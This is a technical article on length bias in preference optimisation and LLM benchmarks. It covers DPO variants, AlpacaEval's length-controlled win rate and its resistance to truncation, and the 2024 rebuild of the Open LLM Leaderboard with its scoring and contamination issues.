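None of the older remedies is reliable across these rows. R-DPO removed most of the added length on MultiPref and all of it on Tülu 2, but hardly any on HH. SamPO more than halved the answers on HH, yet its answers were longer than DPO's on TL;DR and on the 0.5B model. (The five-token difference on Llama 3.1 8B is within the variation between runs.)

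A shorter average answer length can also hide an overcorrection. Ferrara and colleagues tested how accurately each model's implicit reward predicted the raters' choices on new pairs. After plain DPO, accuracy was higher on pairs whose answers differed markedly in length, by about 13 percentage points on the 0.5B model, which suggests that the reward depended partly on length. BA-DPO reduced this gap to between 0 and 2 points while removing about half of the added tokens. R-DPO with an $\alpha$ of 0.005 turned the gap negative, at −4 points, so the reward had begun to favour shorter answers. With an $\alpha$ of 0.02, a value from the earlier literature, R-DPO shortened answers to 138 tokens, less than half their length before DPO.

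It is unclear whether BA-DPO's shorter answers are as good as DPO's. Ferrara and colleagues scored quality with a reward model, and on Llama 3.1 8B, methods with longer answers scored higher. BA-DPO scored 6.1 and DPO 6.5, but these scores don't show how much of the difference is due to quality.

Developers have also moved from a single run of DPO to several rounds. In each round, the model writes new answers, a reward model or the trained model itself labels them, and DPO runs again. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* that biases accumulate over these rounds. In the Tülu 2 experiments of Lu and colleagues, updating the reference model between rounds raised the average length of DPO's answers from 372 to 400 tokens. More recently, Cai, Zhu and colleagues, in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via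 Response-Conditioned Modeling*, taught length as a separate skill by adding training examples with explicit length requirements, so that the model can distinguish what people like in an answer from how long they asked it to be.

### Biased labels or a biased loss?

Biased labels alone can produce a large effect. Ferrara and colleagues showed this with an attribute almost unrelated to length. They added signatures to UltraFeedback answers and simulated raters who favoured women's names. When two answers differed only in the name, these raters chose the one with the woman's name about 72 percent of the time. DPO then raised the probability that the 0.5B model would sign with a woman's name from 50 to 96 percent. A first name is one to three tokens long, so the number of terms in the sum can hardly explain this increase.

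The labels also explain why answers get longer rather than shorter better than the loss does. If the longer answer won exactly half the time, the larger updates from long answers would push towards length in half of the pairs and away from it in the other half. At the start of training, when all pairs have equal weight, these updates should roughly cancel out. The sum over tokens can magnify a bias towards length, but the bias has to come from something else. If the sum were the main cause, SamPO should also shorten answers everywhere, which it does not.

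Label bias does not fully determine what DPO learns. MultiPref's raters favoured answers with Markdown formatting (headings, bold type and lists) almost exactly as strongly as they favoured longer ones. DPO made the 0.5B model's answers a third longer, but raised the share with Markdown only from 58 to 62 percent, which is within the variation between runs. The sum over tokens in DPO's loss might explain why length grew so much more. A simpler possibility is that the model had fewer examples to learn formatting from, since only 26 percent of the judgments compared answers that differed in formatting.

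The effect also depends on the starting model. With the same loss and the same UltraFeedback pairs, DPO lengthened the answers of Tülu 2 13B by 42 percent but did not change the length of Llama 3 8B Instruct's. Lu and colleagues attribute this stability to Meta's own preference training. Llama 3's answers were already 421 tokens long, longer than Tülu 2's after DPO, so its answers may have grown in the same way before its release.

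On balance, the evidence favours biased labels as the main cause, with their effect magnified by a low $\beta$ and by how the implicit reward behaves on new text. The sum over tokens contributes in some set-ups, but the size and even the direction of its effect vary.

Developers cannot determine how much of the added length a model should keep by improving the loss function. Ferrara and colleagues prove that preference labels alone cannot distinguish an attribute that makes answers better from one that all raters wrongly favour to the same degree. For example, raters who pick the longer answer because it explains more can make the same recorded choices as raters who pick it because it looks thorough. Developers therefore have to decide how much length to remove or collect judgments from people they know to be free of the bias.

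## January to April 2024: the length-controlled AlpacaEval score

On 12 March 2024, AlpacaEval's developers began ranking models by the length-controlled (LC) win rate, which estimates how often the judge would prefer a model's answers to the baseline's if both were the same length. The judge still read the same answers, and the developers then used a regression to correct its verdicts. At the time, three open entries with unusually long answers ranked second, third and fourth by the uncorrected score, ahead of every Anthropic model and every version of GPT-4 except the baseline.

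### A stronger baseline and longer answers

On 3 January 2024 the developers released AlpacaEval 2.0, which replaced the old baseline, text-davinci-003, with GPT-4 Turbo and also made GPT-4 Turbo the judge. The judge outputs a single token naming the better answer, and the software reads the probability of each choice. If a model's answer has a probability of 0.7, the model gets 0.7 of a win, where it used to get a whole one. The win rate is the average of these fractions. According to the software's documentation, *alpaca eval*, the single-token replies and fractional wins reduced the judge's length bias, which surprised the developers.

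The new baseline spread out the scores at the top of the table. Llama 2 Chat 70B, which had won 92.7 percent of its comparisons with text-davinci-003, won only 13.9 percent against GPT-4 Turbo. It now ranked below GPT-3.5 Turbo (14.1 percent) and Claude 2 (17.2 percent), both of which it had outranked in autumn 2023. But GPT-4 Turbo's answers averaged 2,049 characters, so GPT-4-0613, which averaged 1,140, now competed against answers almost twice as long as its own.

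In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B and then ran two rounds of DPO. In each round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored them on a five-point scale. DPO then used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. The AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate rose from 9.9 percent before DPO to 15.4 percent after the first round and 20.4 percent after the second, which put the model above Claude 2 and GPT-4-0613. The average answer grew from 1,092 characters to 1,552 and then 2,552. The MMLU score was almost unchanged, at 69.3 before DPO and 69.4 after.

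Yuan and colleagues wrote that the added length might explain some of the gain. In their own blind comparison on 50 instructions, they also favoured the later versions. This result supports GPT-4's ratings, but they were judging the same long answers, so it cannot show whether they preferred those answers for their quality or their length.

Snorkel AI, an American company that sells tools for preparing training data, did better the same month with a model a tenth the size. It started from Mistral 7B Instruct and ran three rounds of DPO. In each round, the model wrote five answers per prompt, using prompts from UltraFeedback but none of that dataset's answers. PairRM, a small open reward model that compares two answers to the same instruction, ranked the five. DPO then used the top answer as preferred and the bottom answer as dispreferred. The final model won 30.2 percent of its AlpacaEval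 2.0 comparisons and ranked third.

Snorkel AI then had the model write 16 answers to each test instruction and submitted the one that PairRM ranked highest, a method called best-of-16. Without further training, this raised the score to 34.9 and the rank to second. The submitted answers averaged 2,616 characters. Snorkel AI warned on the model's page that GPT-4 Turbo was biased towards long answers, that PairRM might be too, and that this could be one reason for the high rank.

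In March, Contextual AI announced a score of 33.2, second among the entries that AlpacaEval's maintainers had verified by generating the answers themselves. Its model used KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs. Contextual AI's *Contextual_KTO_Mistral_PairRM* lists Snorkel AI's PairRM-ranked answers as its training data, and the model's answers averaged 2,521 characters. Another entry combined PairRM with the larger Yi 34B Chat and scored 31.2, with answers averaging 2,195 characters. These two high-ranking entries and Snorkel AI's all depended on PairRM, so a bias toward longer answers in that one small model could have affected all three.

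### Two proposals from users

In Snorkel AI's *How Snorkel topped the AlpacaEval leaderboard (and why we’re not there anymore)* (2024), Hoang Tran, one of the engineers behind the Snorkel model, wrote that PairRM favoured longer answers and had made the model more likely to write them. The company asked in a GitHub issue for AlpacaEval scores to be adjusted for length.

Viet Hoang Tran Duong proposed a length-balanced win rate on GitHub. It splits a model's answers into those longer than the baseline's and those shorter, computes a win rate for each group, and averages the two. Suppose a model's answers are longer than the baseline's on 90 percent of the instructions, and it wins 40 percent of those comparisons and 20 percent of the rest. Its raw win rate is 38 percent, and its length-balanced win rate is 30 percent. A weakness of this method is that the 20 percent figure, which counts for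 half of the average, comes from only about 80 instructions and has a standard error of more than four points.

Balázs Galambosi, an independent researcher, and a Twitter user called Teortaxes proposed length-normalized win rates instead, which divide the raw win rate by some function of the two models' answer lengths. That is easy to compute, but the result is hard to read as a win rate. If a model writes twice as much as the baseline and wins 60 percent of the time, dividing by the length ratio gives 30. From the baseline's side, the same comparisons give 40 divided by one half, or 80. The two shares should add up to 100, and they add up to 110. (The versions people tried in practice used gentler functions than this one.)

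### The counterfactual question

Dubois and colleagues, who now included Galambosi, began by asking what a model's win rate would be if its answers were the same length as the baseline's.

"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" treats length as a mediator, meaning a variable through which a cause produces part of its effect. Swapping one model for another changes the judge's verdict directly, because the new model may know more or explain better. It also changes the verdict indirectly, because the new model may write more and the judge favors long answers. In the example of the squeaking bicycle chain, the padded answer could win only because of its length, since both answers contained the same four steps. The controlled direct effect is the effect that remains when the mediator is held at a chosen value, which here is a length difference of zero.

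To estimate it, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference on each instruction:

$$q(y=1) = \sigma\Bigg(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{len}(z_m) - \mathrm{len}(z_b)}{\mathrm{std}\big(\mathrm{len}(z_m) - \mathrm{len}(z_b)\big)}\right)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Bigg)$$

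Here $m$ is the model under test, $b$ is the baseline, $z_m$ and $z_b$ are their answers to instruction $x$, and $y=1$ means that the judge prefers the model's answer. The function $\sigma$ is the one DPO uses to turn rewards into probabilities. The other Greek letters are coefficients of the regression, not weights of either language model.

The model term is the advantage that a model has on every instruction, whatever the length of its answers.

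The length term divides the difference in length between the two answers by the standard deviation of such differences, then applies $\tanh$, so each additional standard deviation adds much less than the one before. Differences of one, two and three standard deviations become 0.76, 0.96 and 0.995. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ determines how strongly length affects the verdict for this model.

The instruction term accounts for the baseline being weaker on some instructions than on others. A high $\gamma_x$ marks an instruction on which GPT-4 Turbo tends to lose, and $\psi_m$ adjusts how much a given model benefits. Dubois and colleagues include the term because it makes the other estimates more precise. It also guards against wrongly attributing wins to length when a model happens to write its longest answers to the instructions that GPT-4 Turbo handles badly.

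### Fitting the terms and removing one

The leaderboard already had the judge's verdicts on more than 120 models. Dubois and colleagues first fitted one regression to all these verdicts, with $\psi_m - \psi_b$ fixed at 1, and kept only the 805 values of $\gamma_x$. They then estimated each model's three remaining coefficients, $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$, separately from its own 805 verdicts. Because the baseline never changes, its coefficients can be absorbed into the model's.

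Each model is fitted separately, so a new entry does not change the other models' scores. The difficulty values stay as the developers first estimated them. Dubois and colleagues concede that re-estimating them would be slightly more accurate, but did not think it worth changing the leaderboard with every new entry. With 128 models, there are 103,040 verdicts for estimating 1,189 coefficients, which is ample data, and the fit also uses cross-validation and a penalty on large coefficients to prevent overfitting.

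The correction itself is one step. They set the length difference to zero, which removes the length term, and average what the regression then predicts:

$$\mathrm{winrate}^{\mathrm{LC}}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

The correction changes only the score, without shortening any answers or rerunning the judge. In contrast, the length penalty that Park and colleagues added to DPO in the same month changes how a model writes.

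Suppose a model has a model term of −0.9 and a length coefficient of 0.8, and its answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. This example omits the instruction term. The length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, so the sum is −0.29 and the predicted win rate is 43 percent. Without the length term, the sum is −0.9 and the win rate is 29 percent. The model looks nearly as good as GPT-4 Turbo on the raw table but clearly worse on the corrected one. If its answers were instead one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's, its raw score would be 18 percent and its corrected score would still be 29 percent.

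The instruction term changes the result only slightly in this case. If it adds 0.5 on half the instructions and subtracts 0.5 on the other half, the corrected probabilities are 40 and 20 percent, which average to 30 percent.

Dubois and colleagues chose the formula so that the corrected score would keep the properties of a win rate. A baseline compared with itself must score 50. In that comparison, the model coefficients cancel, as do the instruction coefficients, and the length term is $\tanh(0) = 0$ because the answers are the same length. The sum is therefore 0, and $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, which is a score of 50.

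The other requirement is symmetry, which means that if a model beats the baseline 29 percent of the time, the baseline must beat the model 71 percent of the time. Swapping the two reverses the signs of the model term and the instruction term. It also reverses the sign of the length difference, and therefore of the length term, since $\tanh(-u) = -\tanh(u)$. The sum goes from $s$ to $-s$, and $\sigma(-s) = 1 - \sigma(s)$. Adding other terms that change sign in the same way would preserve both properties, so the regression could also correct for lists or other features of style. The fitted coefficients can also be used to predict the result for any two models on the leaderboard, with either as the baseline.

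### Prompting for length

Dubois and colleagues tested how well the correction resists padding by giving six models, including GPT-4 Turbo, the concise and detailed prompts described earlier. The table lists five of the models, and each pair of figures gives the win rates in percent with the concise prompt and then the detailed one.

| Model | Raw, standard prompt | Raw, concise and detailed | LC, standard prompt | LC, concise and detailed |
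|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.0 | 22.9 and 64.3 | 50.0 | 41.9 and 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B-Instruct | 18.3 | 13.7 and 24.6 | 23.7 | 23.0 and 23.2 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 15.8 | 9.4 and 23.2 | 30.2 | 21.6 and 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 15.7 | 9.2 and 24.4 | 25.3 | 18.2 and 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106) | 9.2 | 7.4 and 12.8 | 19.3 | 15.8 and 22.0 |

The correction works very well for GPT-4 Turbo, whose range shrinks from 41 points to 10, and for Mixtral, whose range shrinks from 11 to less than one. The range in points hardly changes for the others. Claude 2.1's falls from 15 to 12, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rises from 5.4 to 6.2.

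Dubois and colleagues measure the spread relative to the average score, which falls from about 25 percent to 10 percent. Some of that drop comes from the higher averages. Using a relative measure is reasonable because a point is easier to gain at 30 percent than at 10, but a developer could still gain a few places by asking the model for more detail. Under the corrected score, Claude 2.1 with the detailed prompt draws level with GPT-4-0613 on its standard prompt.

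A perfect correction would not necessarily give three equal scores anyway, since terse answers can really be worse.

### Agreement with Chatbot Arena

A score that resists padding can still rank models badly, so Dubois and colleagues also compared the LC win rate's ranking of 38 models with the ranking from Chatbot Arena visitors' votes. They used the Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical. It rose from 0.94 for the raw win rate to 0.98 for the LC win rate, the highest of any automatic benchmark they knew of. The typical gap between a model's two ranks therefore fell from nearly four places to about two.

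The evidence for the improvement is weaker than those figures suggest. Dubois and colleagues recomputed the correlations on many random resamples of the data and got a p-value of 0.07 for the gain over the raw win rate and 0.06 for the gain over MT-Bench. Both are just above the usual threshold of 0.05, although they call the increase significant in the paper's discussion. With only 38 models, a few changes in rank can move the correlation by as much as the reported gain.

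In April, LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) provided an outside check and introduced a rival benchmark, Arena-Hard, which uses 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. On 20 of the strongest models, LC AlpacaEval had a correlation of 0.91 with the Arena, the same as MT-Bench, and Arena-Hard had 0.94. A lower correlation would be expected when the comparison leaves out weak models, because every benchmark places those correctly.

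LMSYS argued that such correlations hide how often a benchmark fails to separate two models. It therefore looked at pairs of models that the Arena separates with confidence. A benchmark gained a point for each pair it confidently ranked in the same order and lost a point for each pair it confidently reversed. The average score per pair was 0.81 for LC AlpacaEval, 0.89 for Arena-Hard and 0.26 for MT-Bench. MT-Bench's average was low mainly because its model scores were too close together to separate most pairs.

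This is good evidence that LC AlpacaEval ranked strong models well. It does not show how much the length correction contributed, because LMSYS did not run the same test on the raw win rate. The 20 models tested also did not include the Snorkel, Contextual AI or PairRM entries, whose raw scores had caused the most doubt.

### An attack by truncation

A correction that raises the scores of short answers gives people a reason to submit short answers on purpose. Dubois and colleagues tried this with answers from GPT-4. They kept the answers that were much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cut the rest to a few characters. The raw win rate dropped to 3.7 percent, equivalent to about 30 wins out of 805.

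A simple regression gives the wrong result on such data. The model loses whenever its answer is short and wins whenever its answer is as long as the baseline's. Length seems to explain every loss, so the regression predicts a high win rate if all answers were the same length. The corrected score was 25.9.

The defence is a weak penalty on the length coefficient alone. When either length or the model term could explain the same defeats, the fit now tends to lower the model term, and it uses length only for what the model term cannot explain. This reduced the attacker's score to 12.2 and barely changed the scores of honest entries.

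The attacker's corrected score of 12.2 is still more than three times its raw score, but the attack as tested would not have helped, because every version of GPT-4 on the leaderboard had a corrected score of at least 30 with its answers intact. A subtler attack that shortened only the answers that would have lost anyway might have done better.

Dubois and colleagues applied the same tests to the two users' proposals. For length normalization, they used the best variant they had found, which divides the raw win rate by a logistic function of the average length difference. The spread is how much a model's score varies across the concise, standard and detailed prompts, relative to its average. The last column shows how many points the truncated answers gained over their raw score.

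| Score | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Spread across prompts (%) | Gain from truncation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26 | 0.0 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15 | 40.8 |
| Length-normalized | 0.96 | 15 | 3.6 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10 | 8.5 |

An attacker can greatly inflate the length-balanced score by truncating a model's weaker answers. Almost all the answers that are still longer than the baseline's are then good ones, so the model wins nearly every comparison in that small group, which counts for half of the score.

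Length normalization does surprisingly well, and it resists truncation better than the regression does. Dubois and colleagues preferred the regression because it estimates a defined quantity, its result can still be read as a win rate, and it did slightly better on the other two tests. Its correlation is only 0.02 higher than that of length normalization. This is half the improvement over the raw win rate, which had a p-value of 0.07, so the choice depends mainly on the first two reasons.

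### Who moved

The new ranking changed the top of the table considerably. These figures are from the leaderboard of 19 March 2024.

| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate (%) | LC win rate (%) | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0 | 40.4 | +5 |
| Qwen1.5 72B Chat | 1,549 | 26.5 | 36.6 | +5 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4 | 32.7 | +10 |
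| GPT-4-0613 | 1,140 | 15.8 | 30.2 | +20 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, best-of-16 | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 | −8 |
| Contextual AI's KTO model | 2,521 | 33.2 | 29.7 | −8 |
| Yi 34B Chat with PairRM | 2,195 | 31.2 | 28.8 | −8 |
| Claude 2 | 1,069 | 17.2 | 28.2 | +9 |
| Guanaco 13B | 1,774 | 3.5 | 3.0 | −12 |

Snorkel AI's entry fell from second place to tenth, and GPT-4-0613 climbed from 29th to ninth. Tran responded with good humour, writing that ten words are sometimes better than a hundred and that Snorkel AI cared more about advancing the field than about staying on top of a leaderboard.

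The choice of baseline explains why the long-answer models lost far fewer points than the short-answer models gained. The correction estimates how a model would score if its answers were as long as GPT-4 Turbo's, which were already long. The Snorkel model's answers were 567 characters longer than GPT-4 Turbo's on average, while GPT-4-0613's were 909 characters shorter. Much of the Snorkel model's fall in rank therefore came from other models rising past it. It would still have dropped to sixth or seventh if it had kept its full 34.9 points.

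Dubois and colleagues observe that proprietary models generally rose and that the largest falls in rank were among open models with preference training. They call this consistent with the hypothesis that open models had exploited AlpacaEval's length bias. This careful wording is appropriate because the regression does not account for how a model came to write long answers. It lowers the score wherever longer answers went together with wins, whether the developer was aiming at AlpacaEval, had unknowingly used a biased reward model, or had found that users liked detail. Falls in rank are an especially poor guide near the bottom of the table, where scores are close together. Guanaco 13B, which had no preference training, fell further in rank than the Snorkel model but lost only half a point.

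The length coefficient also comes from observational data, not an experiment. The regression compares a model's answers across different instructions, where some answers happened to be longer than the baseline's and others shorter. If the model's longer answers also tend to have more useful content, the coefficient includes some of the effect of that content, and setting the length difference to zero removes it from the score. If a model's answers are nearly always longer than the baseline's, the regression has few cases of equal length, so the corrected score depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

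In a small test, LMSYS gave GPT-3.5 Turbo two different instructions and scored the answers on Arena-Hard. Telling the model to be chatty lengthened its answers from 328 to 361 tokens and raised its score only from 23.2 to 23.9. Telling it to explain things thoroughly lengthened them to 421 tokens and raised the score to 29.9. The second instruction added more text, so the comparison isn't clean, but it looks as though the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, rewarded detail more than length. AlpacaEval's regression has only one length term, so it doesn't separate the two. Later critiques, starting with *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), relied on this distinction between an answer's length and the information it carries.

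The Snorkel model's makers reported that PairRM had pushed it towards longer answers, which is direct evidence of a length effect. But its training seems to have done more than that. On Arena-Hard, the model scored 20.7 without best-of-16, with answers of 564 tokens, while the Mistral model it started from scored 12.6 with answers of 541 tokens. A 4 percent difference in length can hardly account for eight points. In the same table, GPT-4-0613 scored 37.9 with answers of only 354 tokens, although on LC AlpacaEval it was practically level with the best-of-16 version of the Snorkel model. Arena-Hard's prompts are harder and more technical than AlpacaEval's, which probably explains much of this disagreement, and no correction for length could remove it.

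### The limits of the correction

Dubois and colleagues tested the method only on AlpacaEval, whose instructions are fairly simple and all in English, and with one judge prompt. They also describe equal length as a simplifying assumption. The corrected score is designed to leave out differences in length, but someone choosing a model for a chat program might want to count them, since a model that rambles is worse for that purpose and one that is too brief may be as well.

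The length correction also leaves the judge's other biases in place. According to the AlpacaEval project, automatic judges give more weight to an answer's style than to its content, including its factual accuracy. Dubois and colleagues briefly examined another known bias, a judge's preference for its own answers. They had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each judge the same five models. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5 percent, compared with 32.7 percent from GPT-4 Turbo, but all three judges ranked the five models in the same order, with GPT-4 Turbo first.

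Five models of clearly different strength are easy to rank. When LMSYS used Claude 3 Opus instead of GPT-4 Turbo to judge Arena-Hard, GPT-4-0613 dropped from 37.9 to 30.6, below GPT-3.5 Turbo at 34.7. Starling-LM-7B-beta, an open chat model with seven billion parameters, rose from 23.0 to 45.0. Claude's rankings agreed with the Arena much less than GPT-4 Turbo's did, so LMSYS kept GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

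## June 2024 to 2025: the Open LLM Leaderboard is rebuilt and closed

The Open LLM Leaderboard scored models on tests instead of using a judge whose verdicts could be corrected with a regression, so Hugging Face could only repair or replace the tests. It withdrew a faulty test at the end of 2023, replaced the other six in June 2024, and closed the leaderboard in March 2025.

### DROP's three weeks

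When Hugging Face added WinoGrande, GSM8K and DROP in November 2023, it re-ran more than 2,000 models. clefourrier reported that the ranking of pretrained models hardly changed, while many fine-tuned models with 13 billion parameters or more moved up or down. Most models scored below 10 out of 100 on DROP, including some that did well on the other benchmarks.

Hugging Face traced the low scores to the way its software cut off answers and compared them with the key. A DROP prompt includes solved examples, and good models continued the pattern by inventing another passage after their answer. In one case the correct answer was 10, and the model wrote "10", then a blank line, then "Passage: The 2011 census recorded a population of 1,001,360". The software should have converted both the model's answer and the key to 10.0, but it didn't recognise a number followed by a line break, so it compared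 "10" with "10.0" and gave no credit.

Even without that fault, the answer would have scored only 0.25 out of 1. DROP's F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's words that belong to the correct answer, here 1/7, and the share of the correct answer that the model produced, here 1.

The software also ended each answer at the first full stop. This let models continue into the invented passage, and it also cut an answer of 12.25 to 12. None of the five models examined more closely got a decimal answer right.

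Cutting the saved answers at the first line break instead made DROP scores consistent with those on the other tests, but it could not restore the missing decimals. A full fix would have required re-running more than half of the examples, and the update had already taken eight years of GPU time (first announced as one year). The code also followed DROP's official scoring closely, so a new scoring method would have had to be written first. Hugging Face removed the test about three weeks after adding it.

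### Six new tests

In June 2024 Hugging Face gave three reasons for replacing the remaining tests. Models had reached the human baseline on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC. Some models had trained on test questions or close copies of them, particularly from GSM8K and TruthfulQA, the two tests that had put the December merges in the lead. Some tests were also faulty: MMLU's answer key contained errors, and GSM8K used a badly chosen stopping rule.

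The first and second reasons are hard to separate. Clémentine Fourrier, the leaderboard's lead maintainer, discussed this in *Benchmarks 201*, a 2024 interview on the Latent Space podcast. People score in the eighties on MMLU partly because some of the official answers are wrong. A model that scores higher may therefore have learned those wrong answers, and contamination explains that better than knowledge does.

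The new tests were these. The last column gives the score that a model would expect from guessing.

| Test | What it asks | Form of answer | Guessing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Harder, expert-reviewed version of MMLU | Choice of 10 | 10 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry | Choice of 4 | 25 |
| MuSR | Murder mysteries, object placement and team allocation, in about 1,000 words | Choice of 2, 5 or 3 | 50, 20 or 33 |
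| BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) | 23 tasks, including logic, sarcasm and reading shapes from code | Multiple choice | Varies by task |
| MATH, level 5 | The hardest of a set of school competition problems | Written | 0 |
| IFEval | Instructions that software can check, such as using no capital letters | Written | 0 |

Hugging Face chose tests that seemed largely free of contamination at the time. GPQA's questions were behind a login, which kept out bots collecting training data, but anyone with an account could read the answers.

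None of the six tests needs an LLM judge. Fourrier thought developers should stop using LLM judges, in part because the judges tend to prefer long answers. Most of the tests are multiple-choice because reading the probabilities of a few options is much cheaper than generating text. Even so, testing a model with 70 billion parameters took about 20 hours on hardware that rented publicly for about $100 an hour, or roughly $2,000 in total. Hugging Face ran the tests on its research cluster's spare capacity and stopped them whenever its own researchers needed the machines.

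The new version could also present questions in a model's chat template, the fixed layout of markers that separates the user's message from the model's reply. A user had asked for this in November 2023 because Yi models usually did much better with their own format. The change made the comparison fairer to DPO-tuned chat models, which had been trained with such a format. When Fourrier's team changed only the presentation of MMLU's questions, for example by leaving out the list of options, scores varied by up to 30 points.

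Hugging Face also changed the order in which it tested models. It had been testing them in order of submission, so someone who uploaded many variants at once could fill the queue. Now it let logged-in users vote and tested the models with the most votes first. It began marking a "maintainer's choice" of models from large companies, start-ups, research collectives and individual users with a good record. It had noticed that people hardly used many of the 7,500 models it had evaluated, and that some high-ranking ones had gone through more than 20 rounds of tuning and merging.

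These measures helped readers find useful models, but developers still had an incentive to climb the ranking. Fourrier said start-ups sometimes wrote to thank her team because a high rank had helped them raise money.

### Scores above chance

The first version had averaged raw scores. A model that guessed on WinoGrande, which offers two options, got about 50 points, while one that could not do GSM8K's problems got about 0. Version 2 rescaled each score so that guessing earned 0 and a perfect result earned 100. When Ilyasch2, in *Raw results to normalized results*, asked how to reproduce the published figures, a maintainer gave a rule that amounts to

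$$s_{\mathrm{norm}} = 100 \cdot \max\left(0,\ \frac{s - b}{100 - b}\right)$$

where $s$ is the raw score in percent and $b$ is the guessing score, which is 100 divided by the number of options. For a test with several parts, the software rescales each part and then averages. A model that guesses throughout MuSR gets about 50, 20 and 33 on its three parts, a raw average of 34, but close to 0 after rescaling.

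Hugging Face illustrated the change with two models and two tests, one with written answers and one with two options per question. Model A scores 0 and 52, and model B scores 10 and 40. Their raw averages are 26 and 25, so A ranks higher. But A's 52 is hardly better than guessing and becomes 100 × (52 − 50)/50 = 4, while B's 40 is below chance and becomes 0. The written scores stay the same, so the averages are now 2 for A and 5 for B. (The announcement gives the rescaled multiple-choice scores as 0 for A and about 1 for B, which does not fit the rule, but B still comes out ahead.)

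Rescaling also changes the weight of each test. A gain of one raw point becomes two rescaled points on a two-option test, 1.33 on a four-option test and one on a written test. Because scores below chance count as 0, a model that guesses would average more than 0. On a two-option task with 250 questions, it would average about 2.5 rescaled points, so small differences near the bottom of the scale mean little.

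This rule alone would not have removed the December merges from the top. Trinity-v1 had led Llama 2 70B by 6.9 raw points. Rescaling the old scores increases its deficit on MMLU and WinoGrande, but also its advantage on ARC, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, so it still leads by about seven points or more. Hugging Face had to replace TruthfulQA and GSM8K to remove that lead.

### Who kept their places

Some models rose or fell by as many as 59 places, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct came first with 43.02 points, and Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct came second with 36.67. Five models from the old top ten kept fairly stable positions: those two, Yi-1.5 34B Chat, Cohere's Command R+ and Smaug-72B, which was now sixth.

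Smaug's result is good evidence that it was a capable model. Abacus.AI had released it months before Hugging Face announced the new tests, so its developers could not have tuned it for this combination. Its training data might still have included some of the questions, since MATH and BBH were public, but contamination of GSM8K or TruthfulQA could not have raised its new score directly. It is less clear how much its modified DPO contributed, because Smaug was derived from Qwen 72B, which was already strong. Separating the contributions of DPO and the base model would require running the untuned model on the same six tests.

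All five stable models had at least 34 billion parameters, but small models also did well. Microsoft's Phi-3-small, with seven billion, took ninth place, and Yi-1.5 9B Chat took tenth. Both were new models from companies that did their own pretraining.

The first ranking is weak evidence about the 7B merges of December. Hugging Face began by evaluating the models on its own list, so a merge could be missing from the top ten because nobody had tested it yet. The full set of results is better evidence. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 BBH tasks. One factor accounted for much of what the tasks had in common, and it appeared to be a proxy for model size. BBH is only one of the six tests, but a 7B model is unlikely to overtake a 70B one through merging on a test where scores largely follow size.

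A model could fall far in rank without having cheated. *Benchmarks 201* calls overfitting or contamination the most likely reason for the largest moves, but the new tests also measured different abilities from the old ones. IFEval favours models trained to follow instructions, and MuSR favours models that can handle long texts. Some models with high GSM8K scores scored close to zero on MATH. They might have been trained on GSM8K's questions, or they might have been able to solve grade-school problems but not competition ones.

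Tuning could also lower a score. Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 4.92 on GPQA, while its pretrained base model scored 19.67. Before rescaling, these scores were about 29 and 40 percent, so the instruct version did barely better than guessing. Hugging Face wondered whether Meta's extensive instruction tuning had made the model lose some of its expert knowledge. The instruct version still ranked second overall and was well ahead on abilities that GPQA does not measure.

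### Long answers to mathematics problems

Longer answers, which had helped models win on AlpacaEval, could lower a model's score on the leaderboard's written mathematics tests for reasons unrelated to mathematics.

In the first version, the software cut off GSM8K answers at the first colon. For example, a problem might ask how many rolls a baker has left after making 12 trays of 8 and selling 70. A model that replied "12 × 8 = 96, and 96 − 70 = 26" got the point, but one that began "Let's work through this step by step:" scored zero because the software discarded the rest of its reply, even if all of it was correct.

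Several models had scored 0 on GSM8K for this reason and then did quite well on MATH, a much harder test. Most came from 01.AI, the Chinese company that makes the Yi models. Each zero had lowered the model's six-test average by a sixth of the GSM8K score it would otherwise have received.

This makes some of the earlier evidence about DPO harder to interpret. In Upstage's trials, DPO had lowered an SFT model's GSM8K score by about five points. If DPO trained the model to introduce its working with a phrase and a colon, the stopping rule could have caused part of that drop without any loss of mathematical ability. The same rule may have distorted the merging contest, because repeated selection by GSM8K score would favour models that did not use colons over others that could solve the same problems.

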